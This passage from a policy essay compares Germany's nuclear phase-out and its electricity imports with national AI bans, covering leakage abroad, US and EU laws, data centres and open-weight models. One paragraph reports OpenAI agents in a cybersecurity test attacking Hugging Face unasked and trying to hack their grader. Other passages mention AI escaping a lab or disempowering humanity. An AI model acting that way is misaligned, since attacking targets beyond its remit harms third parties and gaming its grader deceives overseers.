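Germans have long worried about these plants. After inspectors found thousands of small flaws in the steel of the Tihange 2 and Doel 3 pressure vessels, the German environment minister asked Belgium in 2016 to shut down both reactors temporarily. Belgium refused. In 2017 the Aachen region began handing out iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid from radioactive iodine.

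Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012), in *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents*, estimated how much the German closures would reduce the risk of fallout. They used a global model of the atmosphere to simulate releases of radioactive caesium and iodine from each of the world's 440 reactors under the weather of 2005. They based the size of each release on Chernobyl's, adjusted for the size of the reactor. They then multiplied the fallout by the probability of an accident.

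On average, only about 8 percent of the caesium came down within 50 km of a plant, and about half travelled more than 1,000 km. An accident in Western Europe would contaminate about 165,000 square kilometres, almost half the size of Germany, and affect 28 million people. The threshold for contamination was 40 kilobecquerels per square metre, which the International Atomic Energy Agency used after Chernobyl. According to the Max Planck Society's *Probability of contamination from severe nuclear reactor accidents is higher than expected*, people in south-western Germany faced the highest risk in the world because many reactors stood near the borders with France and Belgium and the wind usually blows from the west.

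Lelieveld and colleagues then switched off all 17 German reactors in the model. Expected caesium fallout in Germany fell by about half but was still among the highest in the world. In Europe, only France and Belgium had a higher overall risk. In another run, they left the German reactors on and switched off those in France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the Czech Republic. This reduced the risk in Germany more than switching off the German reactors did. Lelieveld concluded that countries should consider phasing out nuclear power together.

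This result shows how much Germany gained by closing its own reactors, although critics of the phase-out can also cite it, since more than half of the danger seems to come from plants that Germany cannot close. Expected fallout from different reactors adds up, so the 17 German reactors must have contributed a little under half of the total in Germany, and the roughly 77 reactors in the five neighbouring countries a little over half. An average German reactor therefore contributed about four times as much to the risk in Germany as an average reactor in those countries.

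The closures would have had to cause the neighbours to run some 70 additional reactors to cancel the benefit for people in Germany. Instead, by the end of 2025, the same five countries had about 70 reactors, seven fewer than before. Belgium had closed five, France had closed the two at Fessenheim and opened a new one at Flamanville, and Switzerland had closed Mühleberg. This doesn't prove that the German closures had no effect, because more reactors might have closed without them. Still, it seems unlikely that Germany moved much of its reactor risk to countries that ended up with fewer reactors.

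The estimate is rough because it treats every reactor as equally likely to melt down, whatever its age, design or location. If German reactors were half as likely to have an accident as the neighbours' reactors, closing them would have reduced the risk by about a third instead of a half. German plants had a good reputation, but several of the eight that closed in 2011 were old.

Reactor age is one way to refine the comparison. The Austrian project flexRISK uses three scenarios. The first includes all reactors operating in January 2011, the second leaves out eight German and two British units that closed that year, and the third also leaves out every reactor that started before 1980. Seven of the reactors in the table above started before 1980, and all but the two at Beznau have closed. Germany's neighbours have therefore already carried out much of the third scenario along the border.

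The size of the risk is far less certain than the share that came from German plants. Lelieveld and colleagues counted four meltdowns in about 14,500 reactor-years, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 3,625 reactor-years, which they rounded to one per 5,000. At that rate, the world's 440 reactors would have a major accident about every 11 years. Counting Fukushima as one accident would halve the unrounded rate. Schreurs remembers a figure of one in 10,000 years for each reactor, which would mean an accident about every 23 years with about 430 reactors.

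The estimate that Jarvis and colleagues cited is much lower, equivalent to one Fukushima-sized accident roughly every 90 to 220 years on average. It is based on research covering 216 nuclear accidents and incidents. Even Institut Biosphère's *EUNUPRI2019* (2019), a study for a Swiss anti-nuclear group, draws on that research.

The amount of radiation released is uncertain too. Early estimates for Fukushima were up to ten times lower than for Chernobyl, and Lelieveld and colleagues accept that their results may be a worst case. Estimates of the financial damage have also changed a lot. France's institute for radiation protection put the cost of the same type of accident at €5,800 billion in 2007 and €450 billion in 2013, according to Piguet (2024), a study of a hypothetical accident at Cattenom that Greenpeace published.

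These uncertainties matter a great deal for judging whether the closures were worthwhile, but less for the import argument. If every accident released a tenth as much caesium, fallout from German and foreign plants would shrink by the same proportion, and closing the German plants would still remove about half of the remaining fallout.

Most of the remaining danger has little to do with German imports. Cattenom was running long before 2011 and would be just as close to Germany if Germany bought nothing from France. Refusing its electricity would protect the people of Saarland only if it led EDF to close the plant. The Ethics Commission instead wanted to use diplomacy to secure binding European safety rules, penalties for badly designed or badly run plants, and liability that matched the possible damage. It also wanted the European stress tests to include the criteria of Germany's Reactor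 Safety Commission, so that foreign plants that would have failed in Germany could not pass elsewhere and sell electricity to Germans.

### Setting an example

A ban can also reduce risk abroad if other countries copy it. The Ethics Commission expected a successful withdrawal to have "a huge impact in other countries". It hoped Germany would weaken the belief that protecting the climate requires nuclear power, and show that an industrial economy could do well without it.

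For a few years this seemed plausible. Schreurs saw signs in 2014 that other European countries were also moving away from nuclear power, but most of them have since reversed course.

| Country | As Schreurs described it in 2014 | What happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Hoped to close its last reactor in 2025 | Closed five of seven, extended the other two to 2035 and repealed its phase-out law |
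| France | Working to cut the nuclear share of its electricity from 78 to about 50 percent | Dropped the 50 percent target in 2023 and planned new reactors |
| Italy | Over 90 percent of voters had rejected the government's nuclear plans | Joined a French-led group of EU states that favour new reactors |
| Switzerland | Planned to close its last reactor in 2034 | Government proposed in 2025 to lift the ban on new reactors |

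Belgium's reversal is the most striking, because its phase-out law was almost as old as Germany's. Three reactors had already closed when parliament repealed the law in May 2025, and two more closed later that year. Belgium carried out much of the original plan even though it gave up the goal.

In the same month, Brussels Signal's *Germany drops opposition to nuclear power at EU level* cited a Financial Times report that the new German government would stop blocking French efforts to treat nuclear power like renewable energy in EU law. Germany, Austria and a few other countries had opposed those efforts for years. The new position did not reopen any reactors, and the governing parties' coalition agreement included no plans to reopen them.

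In March 2026, at a nuclear summit near Paris, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, a German Christian Democrat, called the move away from nuclear power a "strategic mistake", according to DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026). Chancellor Friedrich Merz regretted the phase-out but said it was too late to reverse it. The environment minister, Carsten Schneider of the Social Democrats, defended it, arguing that a risky technology that still needs state support after three quarters of a century is not worth returning to when there are better alternatives. By then, France had gathered 15 EU states in favour of new reactors.

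Imports probably played only a small part in this. Von der Leyen praised nuclear power as reliable, affordable and low in emissions, qualities that governments began to value more after Russia cut gas deliveries in 2022. Germany's high electricity prices and use of coal did more to discredit its example than the roughly 3 percent of its electricity that came from foreign reactors. Critics can still point to the imports, though, and a government considering the same policy can reasonably ask whether it works only while a neighboring country keeps its reactors running.

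That question would be harder to answer if all of Germany's neighbours had closed their reactors too. Germany would then have had to replace its French imports in the same hours when its neighbours were also short of electricity. A wider phase-out may still be possible, but Germany has not shown that it would work, because it has always had neighbours with reactors.

The Ethics Commission also wanted Germany to show how quickly renewable energy could grow. This part of the example was better received, and many countries have since built far more wind and solar power than was expected in 2011. German subsidies helped to make solar panels cheap, but they began more than a decade before Fukushima, so the phase-out contributed little to the fall in price. Importing nuclear power does not undo this effect, because cheaper solar panels are just as useful in countries that keep their reactors.

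### The charge of hypocrisy

The sharpest criticism of the imports is that Germany judged the risk from reactors unacceptable but now buys electricity from countries where people live with that risk. So either Germans do not really believe the risk is unacceptable, or they think it is acceptable for the French and the Czechs. This criticism does not depend on any of the effects described above.

The best reply is that a reactor's risk depends on where it is. A town that closes a fireworks factory next to its school can go on buying fireworks without contradicting itself, because the children are safer and the purchase does not bring the factory back. Germany's reasons in 2011 were mostly of this kind. The Ethics Commission wanted to rule out risks in Germany, and the Bundesverfassungsgericht judged the law by what it did on German territory. Location also matters because Germany has about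 twice as many people per square kilometre as France, so an accident at a typical German site would probably affect more people.

The reply is weaker if the town's new supplier is next to another school. Doel is just outside Antwerp, where an evacuation would be extremely difficult. If German demand had caused Belgium to build that plant, Germany would only have moved the danger to other people. The defence therefore needs a low leakage rate as well as a local risk, and the rate seems to have been low in the years studied.

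The two groups of advisers would also have to answer the charge differently. The members who compared risks accepted that one country may reasonably approve of nuclear power while another rejects it, since their alternatives and conditions differ. On this view, France has made its own choice and a German customer need not object. But the choice also affects France's neighbours. The Cattenom plant is about as close to Luxembourg as to Germany, and neither Luxembourgers nor Germans had a vote on it. Poles and Austrians could have made the same complaint about German reactors before 2023.

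The imports are harder to defend for members who rejected nuclear power categorically. They held that a catastrophic accident is something that "no one is authorised to ask of other people". If that is true, a French majority has no more right to impose the risk than a German one had, and Germany seems to share in the benefits of that wrong when it buys the electricity. These members can answer that the purchases add almost no risk, as supporters of the Stem Cell Act argued about old cell lines. That answers the accusation that Germany is causing harm, but Germany would still be benefiting from a risk that they think no one may impose.

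Germany would have to leave the common European electricity market to stop benefiting from foreign nuclear power. French reactors lower the German electricity price even in hours when Germany imports nothing from France, because they reduce demand for gas power across the market. German customers saw this effect in 2022, when many of those reactors were out of service and prices rose.

Germany's payments for imports also support foreign reactors indirectly. At roughly €90 per MWh, the 14.3 TWh of nuclear electricity that Germany imported in 2025 cost about €1.3 billion, but most of the reactors could have sold that electricity to someone else at a somewhat lower price. The German closures may also have increased the reactors' income by raising electricity prices. If French prices had risen by the same $1.80 per MWh as German prices between 2011 and 2017, a French fleet producing 400 TWh a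 year would have earned up to $720 million more a year. The true amount was lower, because EDF sold part of its output at regulated prices. Most of the increase would have come from French customers, so a German boycott would not have stopped it.

A boycott would also have meant more coal and gas power in Germany and more deaths from pollution. A person who cares mainly about consequences should therefore prefer the imports, even if they are embarrassing. Someone who cares mainly about not taking part in a wrong might still refuse them, but would have to explain why burning more coal is the lesser wrong.

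The same criticism could be made of France. It had closed most of its coal plants for climate reasons, but in 2022 it avoided shortages partly by buying electricity from German coal and gas plants. Few people concluded that France should have kept all its coal plants open. Countries that share a grid will often use electricity from sources they have rejected at home, and this is hypocritical only if they also tell their neighbours to give those sources up.

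Germany opposed nuclear power in other countries for many years, most openly over Tihange and in the disputes about EU rules. The charge of hypocrisy had some force while it was pressing others to close their reactors, though a country can honestly campaign against something that it cannot yet avoid using. Since 2025 the government has stopped opposing French reactors while keeping its own closed. That is fairly consistent if its concern is accidents on German territory, but it means Germany is no longer trying to persuade other countries.

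## What a national AI ban would stop and what foreign providers could supply

Germany's best defence of its electricity imports depends partly on its reactor closures having caused little nuclear generation abroad. A state that bans a class of AI can offer the same defence only if its ban causes little AI work abroad. The two cases differ because electricity has to cross a border on power lines with fixed capacity, while an AI service crosses it as a small amount of data.

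### The steps of an AI service

An insurance company that uses an AI model to read claims is at the end of a chain of four steps. The first is training, in which a developer sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs).

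Next, a company hosts the model by copying the finished weights onto servers in a data centre. The insurer's software sends a claim to those servers through an API, an online interface between programs. The servers run the model, a step called inference, and send back an answer. Barnett notes that a few GPUs are enough to run a model that took tens of thousands to train. The remaining steps are the sale, which requires little more than an account and a way to take payment, and the insurer's use of the answer.

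| Step | Can it take place abroad? | Which measure would stop it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes | Production ban |
| Hosting and inference | Yes | Production ban, if it covers running models as well as training them |
| Sale | Mostly | Consumption ban or import rule |
| Use | No | Consumption ban |

Customers can use an AI model that is trained and run in another country, and for most office work, such as an insurer's, the distance hardly matters. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a request to a data centre 6,000 km away takes about 30 milliseconds each way. That is short compared with the several seconds a large model often needs to write an answer. The delay would be a problem for a robot that has to react at once.

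A law against "producing" AI has to define production. If it bans only training, a domestic data centre can still run a model trained abroad. If it also bans inference, an insurer that uses AI has to buy answers from foreign servers. Electricity doesn't raise this question, because a reactor generates power in one place and in one step.

### Laws that reach foreign services and laws that do not

The broadest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a permanent ban and a temporary pause. The ban would cover systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause would cover work on systems trained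 with 10²⁵ or more operations, and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

The permanent part of the bill would ban more than production. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article opposing the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason, no person may "develop, possess, fund, or deploy" a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. The first trait is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Both internal and external deployment count.

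It is less clear how the ban would apply to a foreign service. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, proposes international agreements and export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, but does not mention Americans who buy AI from abroad. American courts assume that a federal law applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, so the ban probably would not apply to a foreign company that trains a model abroad. If the company then sold the model's answers to customers in Ohio, a court could well find that it was deploying the system in the United States.

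The customer's legal position depends on whether sending requests to someone else's server counts as deploying a system. An insurer that builds the service into its claims department arguably deploys it internally. A prosecutor might also argue that a paying customer funds the system, though that stretches the meaning of "funds".

The penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison and what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, would work much better against Americans than against foreign providers. Neither would deter a provider with no staff or property in the United States, so the government would have to act against its customers or the companies that process its payments.

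The pause looks more like the German phase-out. American developers would have to stop work on advanced systems, while a foreign developer could finish a new one and offer it to Americans during the pause. The permanent ban would prevent this if the new system had a precursor trait. That exception might be wide because, as Reason points out, the sponsors have described today's models as able to automate research. After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a federal charter, according to Stan. This requirement would be an import rule when applied to foreign sellers. Developers would also then need the department's approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

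The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers foreign services more clearly. Article 2 applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market from abroad. It also applies to "deployers" in the EU, which the act defines as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for non-personal purposes, so there is much less doubt about the insurer. The act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, so a company in Vienna can't avoid it by sending data to a contractor on another continent and getting back only the scores.

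Article 5 of the EU AI Act lists the practices that the EU forbids altogether, including social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images, and inferring employees' emotions at work other than for medical or safety reasons. For most of them, the article prohibits placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. This is a consumption ban, so foreign sellers have no advantage over domestic ones.

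But the act does not seem to stop a European company from building such a system for export. "Placing on the market" means the EU market, "putting into service" means first use in the EU, and the act exempts research and development before either step. A firm in Lyon could apparently develop software that infers employees' emotions and sell it to employers outside the EU, as long as nobody used the results in the EU. The firm might need an export licence under separate rules on surveillance technology. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version that would have covered EU companies selling prohibited systems abroad, but the final act left this out.

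The EU therefore bans the use of certain AI systems but not their development, whereas Germany bans only the generation of nuclear electricity. The leakage argument is weak against the European ban because a foreign supplier can't lawfully take over the European customers.

For general-purpose models, the act sets conditions instead of a ban. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold at which the American pause would begin. Providers of such models have extra duties. The act also sets duties related to training. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and according to the preamble this applies wherever the model was trained. A state can thus influence how foreign companies make a product by setting terms for selling it, if they value access to its market enough.

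A bill that U.S. Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 is closer to Lithuania's rule on electricity from Belarus. It would prohibit imports of AI technology developed or produced in China, but Americans could keep making the same technology. The definition covers any technology or intellectual property that could contribute to AI capabilities, which clearly includes a file of model weights. It is less clear whether an answer from a server in Shanghai would count as an import of technology.

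The table uses the same grid as the earlier one on nuclear power and stem cells, with two limits on data centres added.

| Measure | Making it at home | Supplying inputs abroad | Buying it in | Using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US superintelligence bill: permanent ban | Forbidden | Export controls as a policy aim | No express rule, but foreign sellers probably deploy in the US | Deployment forbidden |
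| US superintelligence bill: pause | Work on advanced systems stops | Same policy aim | Apparently open until charters begin | Apparently allowed, unless the permanent ban applies |
| EU AI Act: prohibited practices | Apparently allowed for export | No general ban | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| US bill on Chinese AI | Allowed | Exports to China forbidden | Forbidden if from China | No separate ban |
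| Singapore: pause on data centres | No new sites | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| US bill on data centres | No new sites or upgrades | Not the aim of the moratorium | Allowed | Allowed |

The last bill, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Congress (2026) on 25 March, would halt data centre construction until other legislation protects the public from the dangers of AI. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes the clause, which covers "the construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects". The bill restricts where companies can build, so an American developer could build its next data centre in Canada and serve customers in New York from there. Production could therefore move abroad without any customer changing supplier.

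### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

Singapore tried a limit of this kind in 2019, when its government stopped approving new data centres. It did so because they were using a lot of land and electricity in a small country that generates nearly all its power from gas. By 2020 data centres consumed about 7 percent of the country's electricity. The pause ended in January 2022, but the government kept rationing new capacity. In July 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four applicants, and in 2024 it announced plans for at least 300 more. Singapore had over 1,400 megawatts of data centre capacity by then, partly because companies could finish projects approved before the pause.

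The Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, had about 10 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2021. By 2024 industry analysts counted about 1,600 megawatts, including sites under construction or only planned. Only a few hundred megawatts were in operation.

Singapore's limits surely caused some leakage by sending projects across the strait to Johor, but Johor's growth had other causes too. Land and electricity are cheaper there. Malaysia offered tax incentives, and in 2023 its main electricity company introduced a fast track that cut the wait for a grid connection to about a year. Most of the growth came during the worldwide rush to build data centres for AI, which began after Singapore's full pause had ended. Chinese companies were also looking for capacity outside China.

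By a rough estimate, the restrictions explain less than half of the 1,600 megawatts that Johor had built or planned. Suppose that without them Singapore would have added 150 megawatts a year more than it did from 2020 to 2024, or 750 megawatts in total, and that all of this moved to Johor. But 750 megawatts is more than Johor had running in 2024, so most of the capacity in use could have come from Singapore. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed 150 megawatts, and nobody knows what Singapore would have built.

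Moving production abroad also requires a host government willing to accept it. In 2024, Johor set up a committee to vet new data centres, and within about five months it had rejected nearly 30 percent of applications, largely to protect water and electricity supplies.

Singapore restricted data centres but not the use of AI, so its companies could keep buying computing services from anywhere. The case is good evidence that data centres can be built quickly across a border. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of banning a type of model, because developers could still use the same data centres for something else.

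### Whether foreign providers could meet the demand

The second step of the leakage argument is that foreign suppliers can meet the demand a ban leaves unmet. For Germany this depended on existing power stations and cross-border lines, whereas for AI it depends mainly on chips and the electricity to run them.

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports significant shortages of GPUs and memory chips. It also reports that two countries, in practice the United States and China, control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Whether foreign providers could replace what a ban stops therefore depends heavily on which country adopts it.

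Suppose that a country produces 2 percent of the world's AI services, bans them, and has users who want to buy 60 percent of the lost amount abroad. Foreign providers then need to find 1.2 units on top of the 98 they already produce, or about 1 percent more. They might hardly notice. If a country with 70 percent of world output did the same, its users would want 42 units from providers that produce only 30, so those providers would have to more than double their output or turn other customers away. (These shares are invented, and they assume that each country used its own services before the ban.)

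Chips can also be moved abroad, unlike reactors, and this favours foreign supply. Germany could not move Isar 2 to France after it closed, but the owner of a data centre can sell its GPUs to a company abroad and have them running there within months. New chips would move even more easily, since the factories could send them to foreign customers instead. Barnett notes that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. As long as their production is the bottleneck, a ban in one country frees chips for the others. A state can prevent this with export controls only if it has some power over the supply chain, which the United States has and most countries don't.

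Foreign models may also be worse. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes that test AI compared Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with leading closed models on cyber abilities. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the leading American models completed 28.5 with their safeguards switched off. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. If the United States had banned its own frontier models that month, American companies could have bought a Chinese substitute, but it would have been less capable at this kind of work. The gap might be smaller for ordinary office tasks.

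The second step therefore holds for a ban in a small country, but it would hold only partly for a ban in the United States, at least until foreign developers caught up.

### Whether foreign output would rise

Even when users find a foreign supplier, the third step can fail because the supplier may serve them instead of other customers. In a hypothetical example, a country produces 100 units of an AI service for its own users, and the rest of the world produces 200. After the country bans domestic production, its users give up 40 units, perhaps by switching to weaker models that remain legal, and buy 60 abroad.

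| | Before the ban | After, if foreign capacity can expand | After, if foreign capacity is short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home output | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Foreign output | 200 | 260 | 220 |
| Bought by home users abroad | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Left for foreign users | 200 | 200 | 160 |
| World output | 300 | 260 | 220 |
| Leakage rate | – | 60% | 20% |

If foreign providers have spare chips, they produce 60 units more, and the leakage rate is 60 ÷ 100, or 60 percent. If chips are short, they produce only 20 more, and the leakage rate is 20 percent. The other 40 units come from foreign users, who buy less when the price rises. Imports are 60 units in both cases, so you could not tell from trade figures which had happened. The shortage resembles the busy hour in the earlier example of two electricity markets, when foreign reactors could not produce more.

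A shortage of foreign capacity would end sooner for AI than for nuclear power because a data centre takes far less time to build than a reactor. Construction usually takes one to three years, though sometimes longer if the site must wait for a grid connection, and higher prices give investors a reason to start. A leakage rate of 20 percent in the first year would probably rise toward 60 percent as new capacity opened. Estimates of nuclear leakage for the German closures of 2011 to 2017 range from zero to about 4 percent, and leakage from an AI ban could easily exceed that within a few years.

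It could even exceed 60 percent if the people who build models also move. Barnett thinks relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, and warns that restrictions on research would be less effective if those researchers moved to states that refuse to cooperate. Nuclear engineers who left Germany in 2011 could not move its reactors, but AI researchers who emigrate take much of what matters with them, because they know how to train the next model.

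The leakage rate also depends on what is counted. Suppose the law targets the training of dangerous models. A foreign provider that has already trained one can serve new customers without training another, so leakage might be 60 percent for inference and zero for training. A government should count training runs if it is worried about what happens during training, such as a model escaping from a laboratory, and inference if it is worried about what people do with the answers.

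A ban can also lead to domestic substitution, as when German coal plants replaced reactors. A law that restricts models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation leaves developers free to work below that limit. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest of these rates, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²³ in three years (10²⁵ ÷ 3³). Domestic developers could then legally build a model of the same ability, unless the state had lowered the limit.

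There is little direct evidence on how much AI work a national ban would send abroad, because no country that produces a lot of AI has tried one. The AI Sovereignty Act, introduced in the U.S. Congress in September 2025, would have the Department of Commerce study where critical AI work is moving overseas and report within 240 days, according to congress.wiki (2025). Such a study would help, but it would need a counterfactual to separate work that left because of regulation from work that left for cheap electricity.

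Company leaders talk as if they expect a lot of leakage. According to a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, said in early 2026 that they would support slowing down if other countries did too. Roll Call reports that Casar told reporters some people, including in the industry, had objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. AI companies would lose business under a domestic pause, so their leaders have an interest in this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. Barnett, who has no such interest, also thinks that lasting restraint requires states to verify each other's compliance.

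An international ban is meant to cut off the foreign supply of new models while letting people keep the existing ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs and limits dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe applications. In the version Barnett describes, states prohibit training above a threshold, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, and let people go on running existing models. Leakage would then be limited to countries outside the coalition. If the United States and China hold about 90 percent of the relevant computing power, those countries would start with about 10 percent, though they would have a strong incentive to acquire more.

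### Payments that fund the next model

Buying electricity from an old reactor does little to get a new one built, but buying an AI service can help fund the next model. The developer pays to train a model once and spreads that cost over all its customers, so each additional customer makes the next training run easier to afford.

Suppose users in the country with the ban pay a foreign developer €2 billion a year, and answering their requests costs €1 billion. If the next model costs €4 billion to train, the remaining €1 billion covers a quarter of it. That share shrinks unless sales grow quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of leading-edge models rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. At that rate, a model would cost €8 billion to €14 billion a year later, and the same €1 billion would cover 7 to 13 percent.

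The ban does not cause all the AI development that these payments fund, because without it the same users would have paid a developer at home, who would also have trained a new model. If they now buy 60 units instead of 100, total spending falls unless the price rises by at least two thirds. The ban therefore moves money from domestic developers to foreign ones and may reduce the total. Whether this is an improvement depends partly on which developers are more careful.

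Frontier developers also rely on loans and investment. Woodward and Rogoyski write that most carry more debt relative to income than almost any other industry would tolerate. Lenders and investors care about future customers, so a ban that sends a whole country's demand abroad makes it easier for foreign developers to raise money. A contract worth €1 billion a year may help a developer raise several times that amount. The German closures had a similar effect on owners of foreign reactors by raising the price of electricity, but it was too small to make much difference.

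### Knowing who the supplier is

An AI service is easier to trace than electricity. An insurer that uses one knows which company runs the server, because it has an account with that company and pays its bills, and it usually knows the name of the model too. A state can therefore forbid its companies to buy from a named AI provider, or allow only models that an inspector has approved. Neither rule would work for electricity from a single reactor on a shared grid.

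The EU's AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before placing a general-purpose model on the market, so the authorities have someone to contact. A state could also copy the cut-off date from the German Stem Cell Act and admit only models that existed before its ban. This rule would suit AI better than electricity, since a known model has a release date and can serve new customers without another training run. However, the fees those customers pay could fund the model's successor, a problem the stem cell rule hardly had.

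Regulators could not always identify which foreign models people were using, or who was using them. Many companies sell software that passes requests on to another company's model, and their customers may not know which one. A provider can also switch models without changing the interface. Users can hide their location, and sellers may not know where they are. When the American government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones. An import rule would therefore work best on large companies, which have auditors and more to lose if they are caught breaking it. Those companies probably account for much of the spending, but not for the most dangerous uses.

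### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run the models on their own hardware. Moonshot AI scheduled the release of Kimi K3's weights for July 2026. Barnett puts the size of the leading open models at about one terabyte. Downloading one takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, a common speed for office connections, and the user then no longer needs a foreign supplier.

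Such a model distorts the leakage calculation. If home users in the example run 25 of their 60 units on downloaded models, they buy only 35 abroad, and foreign output rises by at most 35. The measured leakage rate falls from 60 to 35 percent, but this makes nobody safer, because the other 25 units are produced at home. Running the models at home is evasion if the law forbids inference, but legal if it forbids only training.

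A company that downloads a free model and runs it on its own servers pays the developer nothing, so it does not directly fund the next model. The developer may still gain, since many sell a hosted version of the same model, and a popular free release attracts customers and investors. But a national ban on payments to foreign developers would not stop companies from using models they had already downloaded.

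Tracing also becomes harder. The original publisher is usually known, but anyone can alter the weights, rename the model and pass it on. The AI Act partly reflects this difficulty by excusing providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from appointing a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk. The prohibited practices stay prohibited whatever the licence. The American bill goes further and bans possession of a prohibited system, and the sponsors' summary counts a system as superintelligent if someone can easily modify it to become so. A downloaded model could fall under both provisions.

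A ban on possessing AI models would be hard to enforce because a copy of the weights fits on a single drive, whereas training a frontier model takes a building full of chips that inspectors can find. Barnett argues that states may be unable to prove to each other that they have deleted every copy of a dangerous model, even if they have. An import rule can stop a foreign service on the day it takes effect, because the provider has to keep answering requests. To stop a downloadable model, the state has to act before the weights are published.

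## What imported AI does to the reasons for a ban

The last step of the leakage argument is that the harm a ban targets occurs no matter where production or use takes place. This was mostly false for German reactors, because a reactor is most dangerous to the people who live near it. For AI, it depends on why people want the ban. Some worry that data centres strain the local power grid, others that chatbots manipulate their users, and others that humans could lose control of a very capable system. Importing AI doesn't strain the grid at home, but it still exposes users to manipulation. A system that nobody can control would be dangerous to everyone, wherever it was developed.

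### Harm where a model is trained or run

Data centres use electricity, water and land, as Rehak notes in *Unverhältnismäßige KI?*, a statement for an inquiry by the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia. A ban on training and inference ends these burdens at home, and importing AI doesn't bring them back, just as importing electricity doesn't bring back the risk from the Isar 2 reactor. The burdens may move to a place like Johor, though Johor can refuse to host data centres.

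A ban on using AI does less for people who live near a data centre. If companies can still run models there for foreign customers, the centre uses as much water as before. It closes only if it depended on domestic customers.

A country with no AI developers has no model weights to steal, so an intruder there can't copy the result of an expensive training run. But someone who steals a model elsewhere can still use it against people in that country.

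AI accidents seem to be the closest parallel to a meltdown, but recent ones have spread beyond where they started. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) points out that nobody had asked them to attack those targets, and that they also tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small. But Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly behaved, could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A reactor in a neighboring country threatens Germany less than one at home, but an attack like this would be no less of a threat if it started on another continent.

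### Harm to the people who use AI or compete with it

A ban on producing AI does little about the harms that come from using it if imports are unrestricted. An insurer that replaces its claims staff with an AI service dismisses the same people whether the servers are at home or abroad. A chatbot that talks a pensioner into a bad investment does as much damage from another country. The ban reduces these harms only if foreign AI is more expensive or less useful, so that people use less of it. It could even make the job losses worse, because the country's own AI developers would lose their jobs too.

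A consumption ban works better against manipulation, at least by services that people buy openly, but it can't stop a propaganda office abroad from writing posts with AI and sending them to voters.

A national ban on AI would protect some jobs better than others. If a country's translators may not use AI, a publisher can order a translation from an agency abroad that does, and the local translators lose the work. The EU's AI Act covers some systems whose output people use in the EU, but a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used AI to design an imported pump. A consumption ban would better protect jobs that have to be done in the country, such as teaching.

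People who rely heavily on AI can also lose skills, and they lose them just as fast with a foreign service. A production ban would add reliance on foreign companies and make it permanent by law. The *Cybernation Deutschland KI Roadmap* from ATHENE, a German cybersecurity research centre, warns that Germany will depend on American and Chinese suppliers as long as it has no frontier models of its own.

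None of Germany's reasons for closing its reactors resembles these harms, because electricity affects its users in the same way whether it comes from nuclear, coal or wind power.

### Harm that can reach anyone

The most serious reasons for a ban are catastrophic misuse and loss of human control. Scher and colleagues list large cyberattacks and new biological weapons among the possible misuses, and think humanity could probably survive them. They consider it a greater danger that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity, because people could not recover. A country that bans AI still faces both dangers from every developer it has not stopped.

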